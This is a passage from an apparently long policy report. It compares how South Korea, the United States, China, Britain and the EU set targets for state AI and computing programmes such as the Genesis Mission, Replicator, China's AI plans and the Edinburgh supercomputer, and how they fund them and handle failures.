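not in January, not in August — at which the ministry had to decide whether any team was close enough to the target to justify another stage. Each gate compared the teams with one another and removed some of them. When the first gate removed too many, the ministry recruited a replacement to restore the planned number. A contest like this can find the best team in the field, but in Roberts and Weitzman's model a gate exists to answer a different question, which is whether the expected result is still worth the remaining cost. The ministry did ask that question in 2026, but in budget talks outside the contest.

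The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon made this criticism more bluntly. The ministry had said that American and Chinese progress made the contest insufficient, and Han answered that both countries were already advancing when the ministry designed it. His criticism is fair about the chips, because a plan that promised each finalist 1,000 chips through 2027 allowed for almost no growth at the frontier. It is less fair about Mythos, since nobody in June 2025 could have known when a model like that would appear.

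The evidence favours the second reading, at least for the original goal. The contest helped to select and perhaps train capable teams, but its scoring gave only a quarter of the points to the measure closest to the 95 percent target, and the team that did best on that measure is out of the contest. Ryu has also acknowledged that the contest "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated". Those running the frontier project may now want some of those companies back.

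Whether the contest should continue is a separate question. Bae argues that many businesses need a cheap, fast and secure model more than they need the most capable one. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that companies and public bodies will choose the contest's models once a Korean frontier model exists. If they don't, the ministry would be paying for the last stage mainly because it had promised to. But the finalists will have invested their own money relying on that promise, and breaking it could discourage companies from joining the frontier project.

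*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that each finalist will be able to choose between joining the frontier project and adapting its model for particular industries. The stronger finalist has more reason to leave the contest for the frontier project, because it has a better chance of winning a share of 10,000 newer chips. The contest could then spend its final year supporting the weaker team, much as the US energy department's second-stage grants attracted the small companies with poorer prospects.

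## How do the United States and China set targets and pay for state AI programmes?

South Korea's ministry asked for 4.7 trillion won before it had settled what its frontier project would do. The United States instead set the tasks first for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump gave it a list of dated tasks in November 2025, but by early December 2026 Congress had still not decided how much to spend on it in the financial year that began in October. China sets its AI goals further ahead than either country and divides the cost among ministries, local governments, state investment funds and companies.

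### The deadlines of the Genesis Mission

A US president can order an agency to do something but cannot appropriate the money for it. In seven places, the White House order that created the Genesis Mission, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the work depend on available appropriations. The order puts the programme under the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and some of the country's largest supercomputers. The department has to connect its computers, data and AI models in one platform for scientists to use on a list of national research problems, or "challenges".

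| Deadline | Task | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Submit at least 20 challenges to the president's science adviser | Published a list of 26 on 12 February |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify computers for the programme | Had named its first computing partners by 27 March |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more securely | Was still working on a cybersecurity plan on 27 March |
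| 22 July (240 days) | Review the laboratories' robotic facilities | The order did not require it to publish the review |
| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | Showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president | Published a fact sheet on the day |

The department may have met the first two deadlines, because the order required it to submit the list and identify the computers, not to publish anything. Zhang (2026) recorded that the challenges were published on day 80, which is consistent with a submission by day 60. It is more doubtful that the department met the third deadline. *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), a set of Department of Energy slides from three days after that deadline, describes an expert group that was still working on a plan for cybersecurity and for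 vetting users.

The US Energy Department demonstrated its Genesis Mission platform a month early. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the audience filled a hotel ballroom in Washington and waited through several delays, and that the demonstration was a video. In it, a user logged in, picked an AI model and received a key to start work. An official from Oak Ridge National Laboratory said the team had set out to create a single login, which had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

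A common login for the laboratories and their partners is useful and was probably hard to set up. But the order called for a working platform for at least one of the challenges, and a recording cannot show how often the system fails or how it handles a problem that the audience chooses. The order also required the energy secretary only to "seek to" demonstrate the platform, so the department could comply without a successful demonstration. No outside body tested the platform. The research teams that received access afterwards will be better able to judge it.

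### Twenty-six goals, then thirty-three

The programme's overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. This aim is not in the executive order, and the department has not set a baseline or a way to measure progress, so it would be hard to judge in 2035 whether the aim had been met.

The 26 challenges vary in how specific they are. One calls for building nuclear plants twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half, which an auditor could check. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found others much vaguer. Its analysis, *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the programme, had only one goal. Most of the 26 came from research the laboratories were already doing. IFP advised the department to drop most of the challenges and set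 numerical targets for the rest.

The department did the opposite, and by November 2026 it had 33 challenges. IFP had predicted that keeping the list short would be difficult. Each laboratory works on different problems, so a shorter list would have left some laboratories, and the members of Congress who represent them, with less. Cohen and Noll saw the same pressure in the large technology programmes of the 1970s.

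Some individual projects have better targets than the programme does, because a manager could use them to decide whether the project continues. A University of California San Diego team has to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Another project is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid within 24 hours.

### Small awards and large ones

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy invited teams to compete for $293 million. According to its *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, a Phase I award pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and a Phase II award pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. Successful Phase I teams may compete for Phase II awards in later rounds.

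The two phases resemble the staging that Roberts and Weitzman recommend, with a cheap test before an expensive commitment, but in the first round teams could apply directly for Phase II. The department announced 278 awards in July, nearly all in Phase I, and 12 more Phase II awards in October. A nine-month project that started in July will finish in April 2027 at the earliest, so the department chose those 12 teams before any Phase I team could report its results. It will first be able to use those results to choose teams in the next Phase II round, if Congress funds one.

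The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 submissions for the Genesis Mission and had funded 297 projects by October, about 6 percent of them. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

The largest award, $60 million over three years, is four times the advertised maximum. It went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory (INL) that will use AI to design, license, build and run nuclear reactors. INL's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) describes the award as "subject to appropriations" and says industry will contribute more than $200 million.

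Those three words probably also explain why the awards add up to more than the $293 million on offer. The July awards came to about $250 million, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the October awards at $159 million, for a total of about $409 million. If the three-year awards include money for 2027 and 2028, the department has announced money that Congress has not yet approved. ARPA-E avoids this risk by setting aside a project's full cost from one year's appropriation, which means it starts fewer projects.

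### The request for $1.2 billion

Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, declined in February 2026 to say what it would cost (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). Its initial funding came mostly from existing budgets. IFP counts $320 million for building the platform, besides the research awards. Some of the total came from a 2025 law that gave the Energy Department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

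In April the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the Genesis Mission. The White House budget document presents this as an investment in seven AI supercomputers, using money left over from a 2021 infrastructure law, but the Department of Energy's figures make it look more like a transfer. In the department's *FY 2027 Summary Table*, the new office gains $1.2 billion while the Office of Science, the main American funder of physics research, loses $1.11 billion. Together, the two would have received about $89 million more than in 2026, a rise of 1 percent.

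Both chambers of Congress rejected the new office. The House of Representatives' bill gives it nothing and gives the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the president requested, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The bill still increases support for AI within the Office of Science, including the Genesis Mission, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy and Water Bill Summary*. The Department of Energy will not publish a total cost for the programme. The committee wanted more detail about the programme's costs and the computers it needs, according to the American Geophysical Union's account, AGU (2026).

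Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* that the Senate's November draft caps funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. This is 39 percent of $1.2 billion, though the two sums do not cover the same things. A stopgap law keeps the department at its 2026 funding until Congress agrees on a final figure, and that law expires on 11 December 2026.

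Gil told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding" and called it a decade-long effort that could not succeed without Congress. The ten-year plan needs an appropriation every year, but the department entered the programme's second year without the first one it had requested.

### Did the programme take money from other research?

Physicists had feared from the start that the department would create new offices by taking parts from the Office of Science, as the journalist Cho reported in late 2025. The budget request a few months later proposed much the same thing. It would have cut biological and environmental research most deeply, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the remainder of one part of that research was to focus on "harnessing AI" and on the Genesis Mission.

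Congress rejected that proposal, so nobody lost a grant because of it. The more serious accusation concerns 2026, when Congress had kept the Office of Science's budget roughly steady. In a blog post for a grant-software company, Almeida (2026) claims that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third because the department was moving money to Genesis. The post is weak evidence for such a large figure. In an interview with Zhang (2026), published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputes that the office is diverting research funds.

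The disagreement is partly about what counts as diverting money. IFP found that most of the programme's money came from the department's regular appropriations, including money for efforts that the Office of Science already funded. Nobody loses funding when a physicist's existing project is relabelled as part of Genesis, but if the department ends that project to pay for a different one that uses AI, the physicist loses a grant even though the office's total is unchanged. Only a comparison of grants by field before and after the programme began could show how often each happened.

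In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, with more than 15 agencies contributing awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). On the same day, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* describes the money as part of an effort to reshape science spending. Most of the $5 billion is therefore likely to be money that agencies would have spent on research anyway.

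### What the companies contribute

Companies have promised more than Congress has. Their commitments rose from over $800 million in July to $2.4 billion in October and $2.5 billion in November. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

Little of this is cash. The companies mostly provide computing time, cloud services and access to their models, and the dollar value depends on the prices they set. Scientists benefit from these contributions but cannot use them to pay a student or buy a microscope.

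Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, describes firms that contribute now in the hope of earning revenue later. Members of the programme's consortium gain access to the department's data and expertise, and 278 research teams learned in July that they would be working with the members' products. Donated computing makes the programme less dependent on Congress in the short run, but it also lets suppliers decide how much computing the teams will have. Companies have no legal obligation to renew a donation when their paying customers want the same chips.

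### Replicator: thousands by August 2025

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, set a clear target for the Pentagon's Replicator programme, promising that American forces would field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. These were to be drones, boats and other machines that could operate with little human control and were cheap enough to lose in battle. Hicks said they would help to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people.

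A normal budget request would have taken most of those 24 months, so the Pentagon began by moving money from existing accounts. It planned to spend about $1 billion over two years and sped up purchases of systems that companies had already developed, such as AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a small drone that explodes on its target. Replicator was therefore mainly a programme to buy and combine technology, and its milestone was to deliver a certain quantity by a certain date.

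By August 2025 the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. The exact number and much of the programme are secret. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in large numbers. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different makers at once. More money could have bought more drones, but the software problem needed research, and two years may not have been enough time.

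In Replicator's defence, the Pentagon often takes two years just to begin a purchase. Hicks had always presented the programme partly as a way to help the department buy faster. That goal had no number or date, so nobody can say whether Replicator met it.

The Pentagon replaced Replicator without publishing a final evaluation. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new group under Special Operations Command, took over the original work. A separate task force took over the second phase, created in 2024 to protect bases from small drones.

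In December 2025, the Pentagon announced Drone Dominance, a $1 billion competition with four rounds over about two years. In the first round, 12 companies were to supply 30,000 attack drones at about $5,000 each. In the last, five companies are to supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each. The programme calls for far more drones than Replicator did, but they are simpler and soldiers can fly them by remote control. In effect, the Pentagon has kept the aim of matching China's numbers and postponed much of the autonomy.

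Its new contest eliminates competitors in rounds, as South Korea's does, but sets absolute targets for range and cost. A drone that meets them remains useful even when a rival builds a better one.

### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan sets relative targets for China's standing in the world and absolute targets for the size of its AI industry. It distinguishes "core" companies, which make AI products, from related industries, which use them.

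| Year | China's intended standing | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall and the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

Measured progress against China's first industry target depends heavily on how the industry is defined. For 2020, the Chinese consultancy iResearch estimated the core AI industry at about 151 billion yuan, just above the target. A research institute under the industry ministry estimated the AI industry as a whole at about 303 billion, so an official could use either figure to report success.

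The industry ministry estimates that China's core AI industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would mean China reached its 2030 target five years early. The planners of 2017 could not have foreseen the demand that chatbots would create, and an industry's size is weak evidence of its rank. The evidence is mixed on whether China has met its targets relative to other countries. Its open-weight models are among the world's best but still trail closed models, at least in cybersecurity. The plan set no test for whether this counts as "world-leading in some technologies".

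Ministries turned the plan into more precise tasks. For example, the industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020 required an average accuracy of 96 percent in recognising spoken Chinese and more than 85 percent in translating between Chinese and English. The ministry then published lists of tasks and invited companies to volunteer for them, with an evaluation at the end. These accuracy targets resemble those that Japan's planners wrote in 1981, but they were much easier to reach because neural networks could already do most of what they required.

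### AI Plus and the new Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The policy calls for AI agents and new kinds of smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

The policy gives no method for calculating the rate. It could mean the share of people who use an AI assistant, the share of companies that have bought one, or the share of new phones that contain one. A state-run survey body counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. By that measure, use would have to nearly double in two and a half years to meet the target. If having a phone with a built-in assistant is enough, the target may be met simply as people replace their old phones.

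China's adoption target has an advantage over South Korea's target because it gets easier to reach as the frontier moves. AI gets better and cheaper, so more people want to use it. A foreign breakthrough therefore brings China closer to 90 percent adoption if Chinese developers can copy it. However, officials may count installations instead of results. A hospital can install an AI system in a week to satisfy an inspector, even if its doctors don't use it.

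China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, approved by the National People's Congress in March 2026, supports AI Plus but sets its main targets for the whole economy. It calls for research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year and for the core digital industries to make up 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030. Growth of 7 percent a year comes to 40 percent over five years. Leading AI companies have recently increased their training costs by more than that every four months, so the plan cannot be a budget for keeping up with the frontier.

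China's five-year plans distinguish binding targets, for which officials are answerable, from expected targets, which the government hopes companies will largely achieve. Research spending has been an expected target, not a budget. It includes everything that companies spend, so a recession or a boom can determine whether the state meets the target.

### Who pays in China

The sums that different Chinese sponsors have announced vary enormously.

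| Payer | Programme | Announced (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry | First projects of the national AI research programme, 2018 | 0.87 |
| City government | Tianjin's AI fund, 2018 | 100 |
| State investment fund | Third phase of the national chip fund, 2024 | 344 |
| State investment fund | National AI industry fund, 2025 | 60 |
| Company | Alibaba's spending on AI and cloud computing over three years, 2025 | at least 380 |

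The ministry gives grants it does not expect to get back, while an investment fund buys shares in companies, hoping to sell them at a profit. The chip fund can operate for 15 years, and its third phase gets a third of its capital from six large state banks. If Alibaba and the fund each spent evenly over their full terms, Alibaba would spend about 127 billion yuan a year and the fund 23 billion. Companies pay for most of the models that make China competitive, much as they do in the United States.

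Local governments add land, tax relief and vouchers that companies can exchange for computing time. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in 2025. Mayors and provincial leaders compete for promotion, so many choose the industries that Beijing has just named, which can lead to a lot of duplication. Chinese media reports in early 2025 suggested that as much as 80 percent of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle. That July, Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

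A soft budget constraint can keep such projects going, since a mayor who hopes for promotion would prefer that any lack of demand for the city's new data centre came to light under a successor. Duplication is partly wasteful, but several cities that back different companies can find a good one that a single ministry would have rejected. Qian and Xu thought centralised economies tended to lose this benefit.

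### When China misses a target

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for domestic suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Analysts often apply these targets to chips. The American research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16 percent of the chips the country used in 2020, and that Chinese-owned firms made only about 6 percent. It expected factories in China to make a little over 19 percent in 2025.

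The Chinese government did not hold a public review. Its leaders had already stopped mentioning the plan by 2019, after American officials complained about it, and later plans set other goals. In the terms used for other programmes, the plan quietly expired. The spending continued, however, and the third phase of the chip fund is slightly larger than the first two combined.

Providing more money after a missed target could reflect a soft budget constraint, but China also had a better reason to do so. A domestic chip was worth more to China in 2024 than in 2015 because American export controls had made the supply of imported chips less reliable.

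Individuals are sometimes punished when a programme fails. In 2022 Chinese investigators detained several senior figures in the chip fund, including the head of the company that ran it, on suspicion of corruption. The timing suggested impatience with the fund's results as well as concern about the alleged crimes, but the public cannot learn from corruption charges which investments failed or why.

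Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, planned to invest 128 billion yuan in a factory for advanced chips, with support from a district government that had no experience of the industry. It ran short of money and pledged its most advanced chipmaking machine as security for a loan. The district took the company over, and a few months later, in 2021, it closed without having produced chips commercially. A proper gate would have required Hongxin to show that it could pay for each stage before it started building the next.

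### The prototype chipmaking machine

China's most important hardware programme has a more definite target. The most advanced chips need a lithography machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. This light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation, so it can print finer lines. The machine produces it by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, and directs it with extremely smooth mirrors because glass absorbs it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it deliver one to China.

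Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. According to its sources, the team includes former ASML engineers and used parts from older machines. Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company, coordinates the participating companies and state institutes. The prototype can generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's deadline for a working chip is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

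These dates deserve some caution because they come from anonymous sources about a secret laboratory, and because they would require China to move much faster than ASML did. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and its customers began selling chips made with EUV in 2019. A three-year gap would be one sixth as long. China's engineers know that the method works and have seen how ASML solved many of the problems, which should save years. But they also need mirrors of a quality that only the German company Zeiss has supplied so far.

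China has missed an expected delivery date for a lithography machine before. According to press reports in 2020, SMEE, the country's leading maker of these machines, was expected to deliver one for a much older generation of chips by the end of 2021. By the end of 2023, the company had still not announced a delivery.

The 2028 milestone is also easier than it may sound. One working chip would prove that the machine can print a pattern, but a factory needs a machine that prints well over a hundred wafers an hour, day after day, with few faults. A government could announce success in 2028 and still be years from producing AI chips in quantity. Meanwhile, ASML has begun to deliver a more precise generation of EUV machines.

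Being behind matters less here than in a race for the first powerful AI. A Chinese machine ten years out of date would still be very valuable to a country that cannot buy a new one, so China has good reason to continue. The sponsor can also judge the work by absolute tests, such as the power of the machine's light and the width of the lines it prints. For both reasons, a long plan with fixed stages suits this programme better than it suits a national language model.

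### Goals, money and failure compared

The president set the direction of the Genesis Mission, and officials and laboratories then supplied most of the detail. China's system is more like this than its reputation suggests. The Party leadership and the State Council set broad aims, and ministries and cities decide what these mean in practice. But China has no independent legislature that can refuse the plan, and the National People's Congress does not reject Five-Year Plans. In the United States, the House could keep the Office of Science's budget intact and ask what Genesis would cost.

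China promises money for much longer than the United States does. In 2025 the Chinese government described a new state venture fund that would run for 20 years, while the Genesis Mission's stopgap funding lasts until next week. Longer funding is an advantage when building a machine that may take a decade. But governments can only keep these promises if they have the money. Chinese local governments' income from selling land fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, and some of the AI funds that cities announced in better years may never reach their full size. The US Congress can also commit money for the long term, as it did for chip factories in 2022.

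Failure usually becomes visible sooner in the United States than in China. Anyone can compare a budget request with the law that Congress passes, lawmakers question officials in public, and auditors publish their findings. But the government kept Replicator's results secret after announcing its target, so the public learned of the shortfall mainly from journalists.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a Chinese state programme has succeeded until a product appears or a company goes bankrupt. This secrecy hides successes as well as failures. In 2023, for example, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found that a Chinese factory had made its processor with a more advanced method than many American officials had expected. Secrecy also lets Chinese managers miss deadlines without embarrassment. This can protect slow research that deserves more time, but it also makes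 unpromising research harder to stop.

### Reaction or rhetoric?

Politicians in both countries talk about a race. To judge whether one state is reacting to the other, it helps to ask what it changed after its rival acted, and whether it would have made the same changes anyway.

The chipmaking machine is the clearest case of one state reacting to the other. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. The United States then pressed the Dutch government to block the delivery, so China had to make its own or do without. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, where it had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. This was a relative target aimed at China, and wide export controls followed within weeks. China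 already wanted its own chip industry and had set up the chip fund in 2014, but the controls made that goal urgent and changed what its engineers had to build.

Replicator's design, at least, was also a reaction to China. Hicks chose large numbers of cheap machines in response to China's many expensive ones, and set a deadline too short for the usual budget process.

The case is weaker for the 2017 plan, because China's engineering academy had been studying a national AI programme since 2015. Two later events probably helped the plan before its release. The Obama administration published a strategy for AI research in October 2016, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in China in May 2017. Similarly, China's premier announced the idea for AI Plus in March 2024, before the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, although the final AI Plus policy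 looks like a reply because it appeared a month after that plan.

US officials describe the Genesis Mission as part of a race, but there is little sign that it was a reaction to a rival's actions. Its founding order describes a race for "global technology dominance" but never names China. The Biden administration had planned a similar programme, and most of the challenges set under the Mission came from existing research. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) notes that officials presented the programme as part of the competition with China while the agencies responsible for it faced large budget cuts. At a House hearing that AIP covered, the Democrat Deborah Ross welcomed the programme but warned that the cuts would damage it.

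Fear of Japan helped DARPA get Strategic Computing through Congress in 1983, but fear of China has not yet helped Genesis as much. One reason may be that American companies already spend far more on AI than the Department of Energy could, so lawmakers who worry about China can believe the United States is competing without Genesis.

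## Why do Britain, the EU and Japan cancel, delay or restart AI programmes?

Britain, the European Union and Japan have cut, postponed and restarted AI programmes, mostly because of trouble with their own budgets. They have done so even though most companies at the frontier are American or Chinese, which means their politicians cannot refuse public money and still expect domestic companies to lead, as American lawmakers can.

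### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised £900 million for a group of AI computers called the AI Research Resource and for an exascale supercomputer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. UKTN's *Labour shelves £1.3bn Tory-pledged AI compute projects* (2024) dates the announcement of the £800 million exascale machine in Edinburgh to October 2023. Ministers also promised another £500 million for the AI Research Resource.

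Labour won the election of July 2024 and withdrew both promises within a month. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) reported that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had warned of "tough choices" and a £22 billion hole in the public finances. According to The Herald, the technology department said it withdrew the promises because the previous government's spending plans contained no new money for either project. The Conservatives replied that the department had underspent its budget, according to Holyrood magazine.

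Both sides could be right. One year's underspend doesn't pay for an £800 million machine, and a minister can announce one before the Treasury has set the money aside. In American terms, the project resembled an authorization without an appropriation.

The University of Edinburgh had already built a £31 million facility for the computer, and installation was due to begin in 2025. The AI Research Resource kept the £300 million that the government had already distributed. In *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) called for a long-term plan that would survive changes in political mood.

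Ten months later Reeves reversed the decision. Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) reports that the government's spending review provided up to £750 million. Spending reviews set departments' budgets for several years, so this promise had firmer backing than the first. In June 2026 Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) described £750 million for a national AI supercomputer as new money. The sums match, so this may be the Edinburgh money announced a second time.

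The building's steel frame was complete by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, opened bidding for the computer itself in July. It expects to name the winner in early 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028. The government has set a maximum price, but nobody will know the full specification until a supplier wins.

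The delay has had some advantages. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, writes in the centre's newsletter (EPCC, 2026) that programmers have had time to adapt widely used scientific software to this type of machine. Chips have also improved, so the same money should buy about twice as much AI computing power in 2027 as in 2025, although companies' largest systems are growing much faster.

The delay also harms scientists because UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, decided to close ARCHER2, the national supercomputer at Edinburgh, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Parsons calls the decision inexplicable.

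Foreign competition did not protect the machine in 2024, even though governments everywhere were already talking about an AI race. The machine still has a purpose, because scientists want it for work such as modelling floods and blood flow in the heart, and that work is just as useful if an American company owns a bigger computer.

### The machines that survived

The £300 million that Labour did not cut helps to show what a cancelled programme might have delivered. The AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project. Universities ran 414 projects on the machines, and about two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations,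 products or services. The users' reports are weaker evidence than the project count, because users who want more time on the machines have a reason to praise them.

In a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer ranking, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Neither became slower, so these falls would matter only if the government had set a relative target, such as a place in the top ten.

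In 2025 the British government pledged to make the AI Research Resource twenty times larger by 2030, and committed more than £1 billion to the expansion. That may not be enough to meet British demand for AI compute, which the consultancy Technopolis forecasts will grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031. Such a long forecast is very uncertain, but London Economics had already found signs that demand was nearing capacity. Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, adds to that demand by giving computing time to the start-ups it invests in.

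### Buying from British start-ups

Sovereign AI also runs a scheme that pays companies to solve particular problems for the state. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced the first four competitions in August, covering hospital productivity, cheaper AI computing, AI for the armed forces, and the security of AI agents. By December the government was describing the scheme as a £180 million one.

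The government pays companies through separate contracts and can pay some of the money upfront. Small firms often lose public contracts because they lack the cash or the track record to compete, so an advance payment can bring in companies that would not otherwise bid. But it also leaves the government with less to withhold if the work goes badly. The companies keep their intellectual property and can sell what they develop to other customers.

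The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) names the first two winners. Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the surrounding systems. Doubleword gets £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British computers for 18 months, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Together the contracts are worth just under 3 percent of the £180 million.

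Doubleword's target needs a clear baseline. If AI chips keep improving at their recent rate, a company could cut its computing costs by about 45 percent in 18 months just by switching to newer ones. Halving the cost on the same chips would be a much better test of its engineers.

Both contracts directly address dependence on foreign suppliers. A ministry that can change models in a day is less vulnerable if an American company or president withdraws one. Spending £3.1 million this way may reduce that dependence more than spending a far larger sum trying to match the most advanced models, although the ministry still needs an acceptable model to switch to.

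### How the EU's gigafactories would work

The EU wants much more computing power than Britain, but intends private investors to pay for most of it. It proposes to build "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training and running AI models. Sedlák reports in *Sliby vs. realita* that the European Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion. The current plan has about €10 billion of public money from the EU and its member states combined, and the Commission now hopes to attract the €20 billion from private investors.

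Meanwhile the number of sites has grown from five to as many as seven, which Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes to strong interest from potential bidders in 2025. Public money per site has therefore fallen from about €4 billion to €1.4 billion, though four of the seven sites can now be smaller than first planned.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys supercomputers, runs the competition. The table combines the competition's minimum sizes with the EU funding per site reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Member states are due to match the EU funding.

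| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Matching money from states | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

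Only the EU's €1 billion for the first phase is secure (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026). The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028, which member states have not yet agreed. If member states match the EU's contribution in each phase, four fifths of the public money is still uncertain.

The public money will pay for computing time, which governments can pass on to researchers, companies and public services. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides, payments start only after officials accept a working first phase. The companies then claim them each quarter for services already delivered, so a consortium that never finishes its data centre would receive nothing.

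This protects taxpayers well, but the companies must raise the construction money first. A bank that lends to them has to judge whether the governments will still want the computing time in 2029 and have the budget to buy it.

Before the second phase, officials and companies would agree on its technology, timing and price. This is more useful than a simple choice between continuing and stopping, because a consortium that signs in 2027 can fill the rest of its building with the better chips of 2028 or 2029. However, the slides give the minimum sizes in H100s, which date from 2022. A bidder could reach 100,000 with far fewer modern chips, and the number needed will fall each year as chips improve.

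### A year of moving deadlines

EuroHPC needed new legal powers before it could hold the competition. The Commission proposed them in July 2025, and the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ten governments, including France and Germany, said in an attached statement (Council of the EU, 2026) that they supported the plan but wanted several critical issues settled before the competition opened. By July, 18 states had joined the purchasing agreement, but Austria and the Netherlands, two of the ten, had not.

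The European Commission planned to invite bids for AI gigafactories in the first quarter of 2026, but did so on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports. The absence of bids by then is fairly weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days before a deadline.

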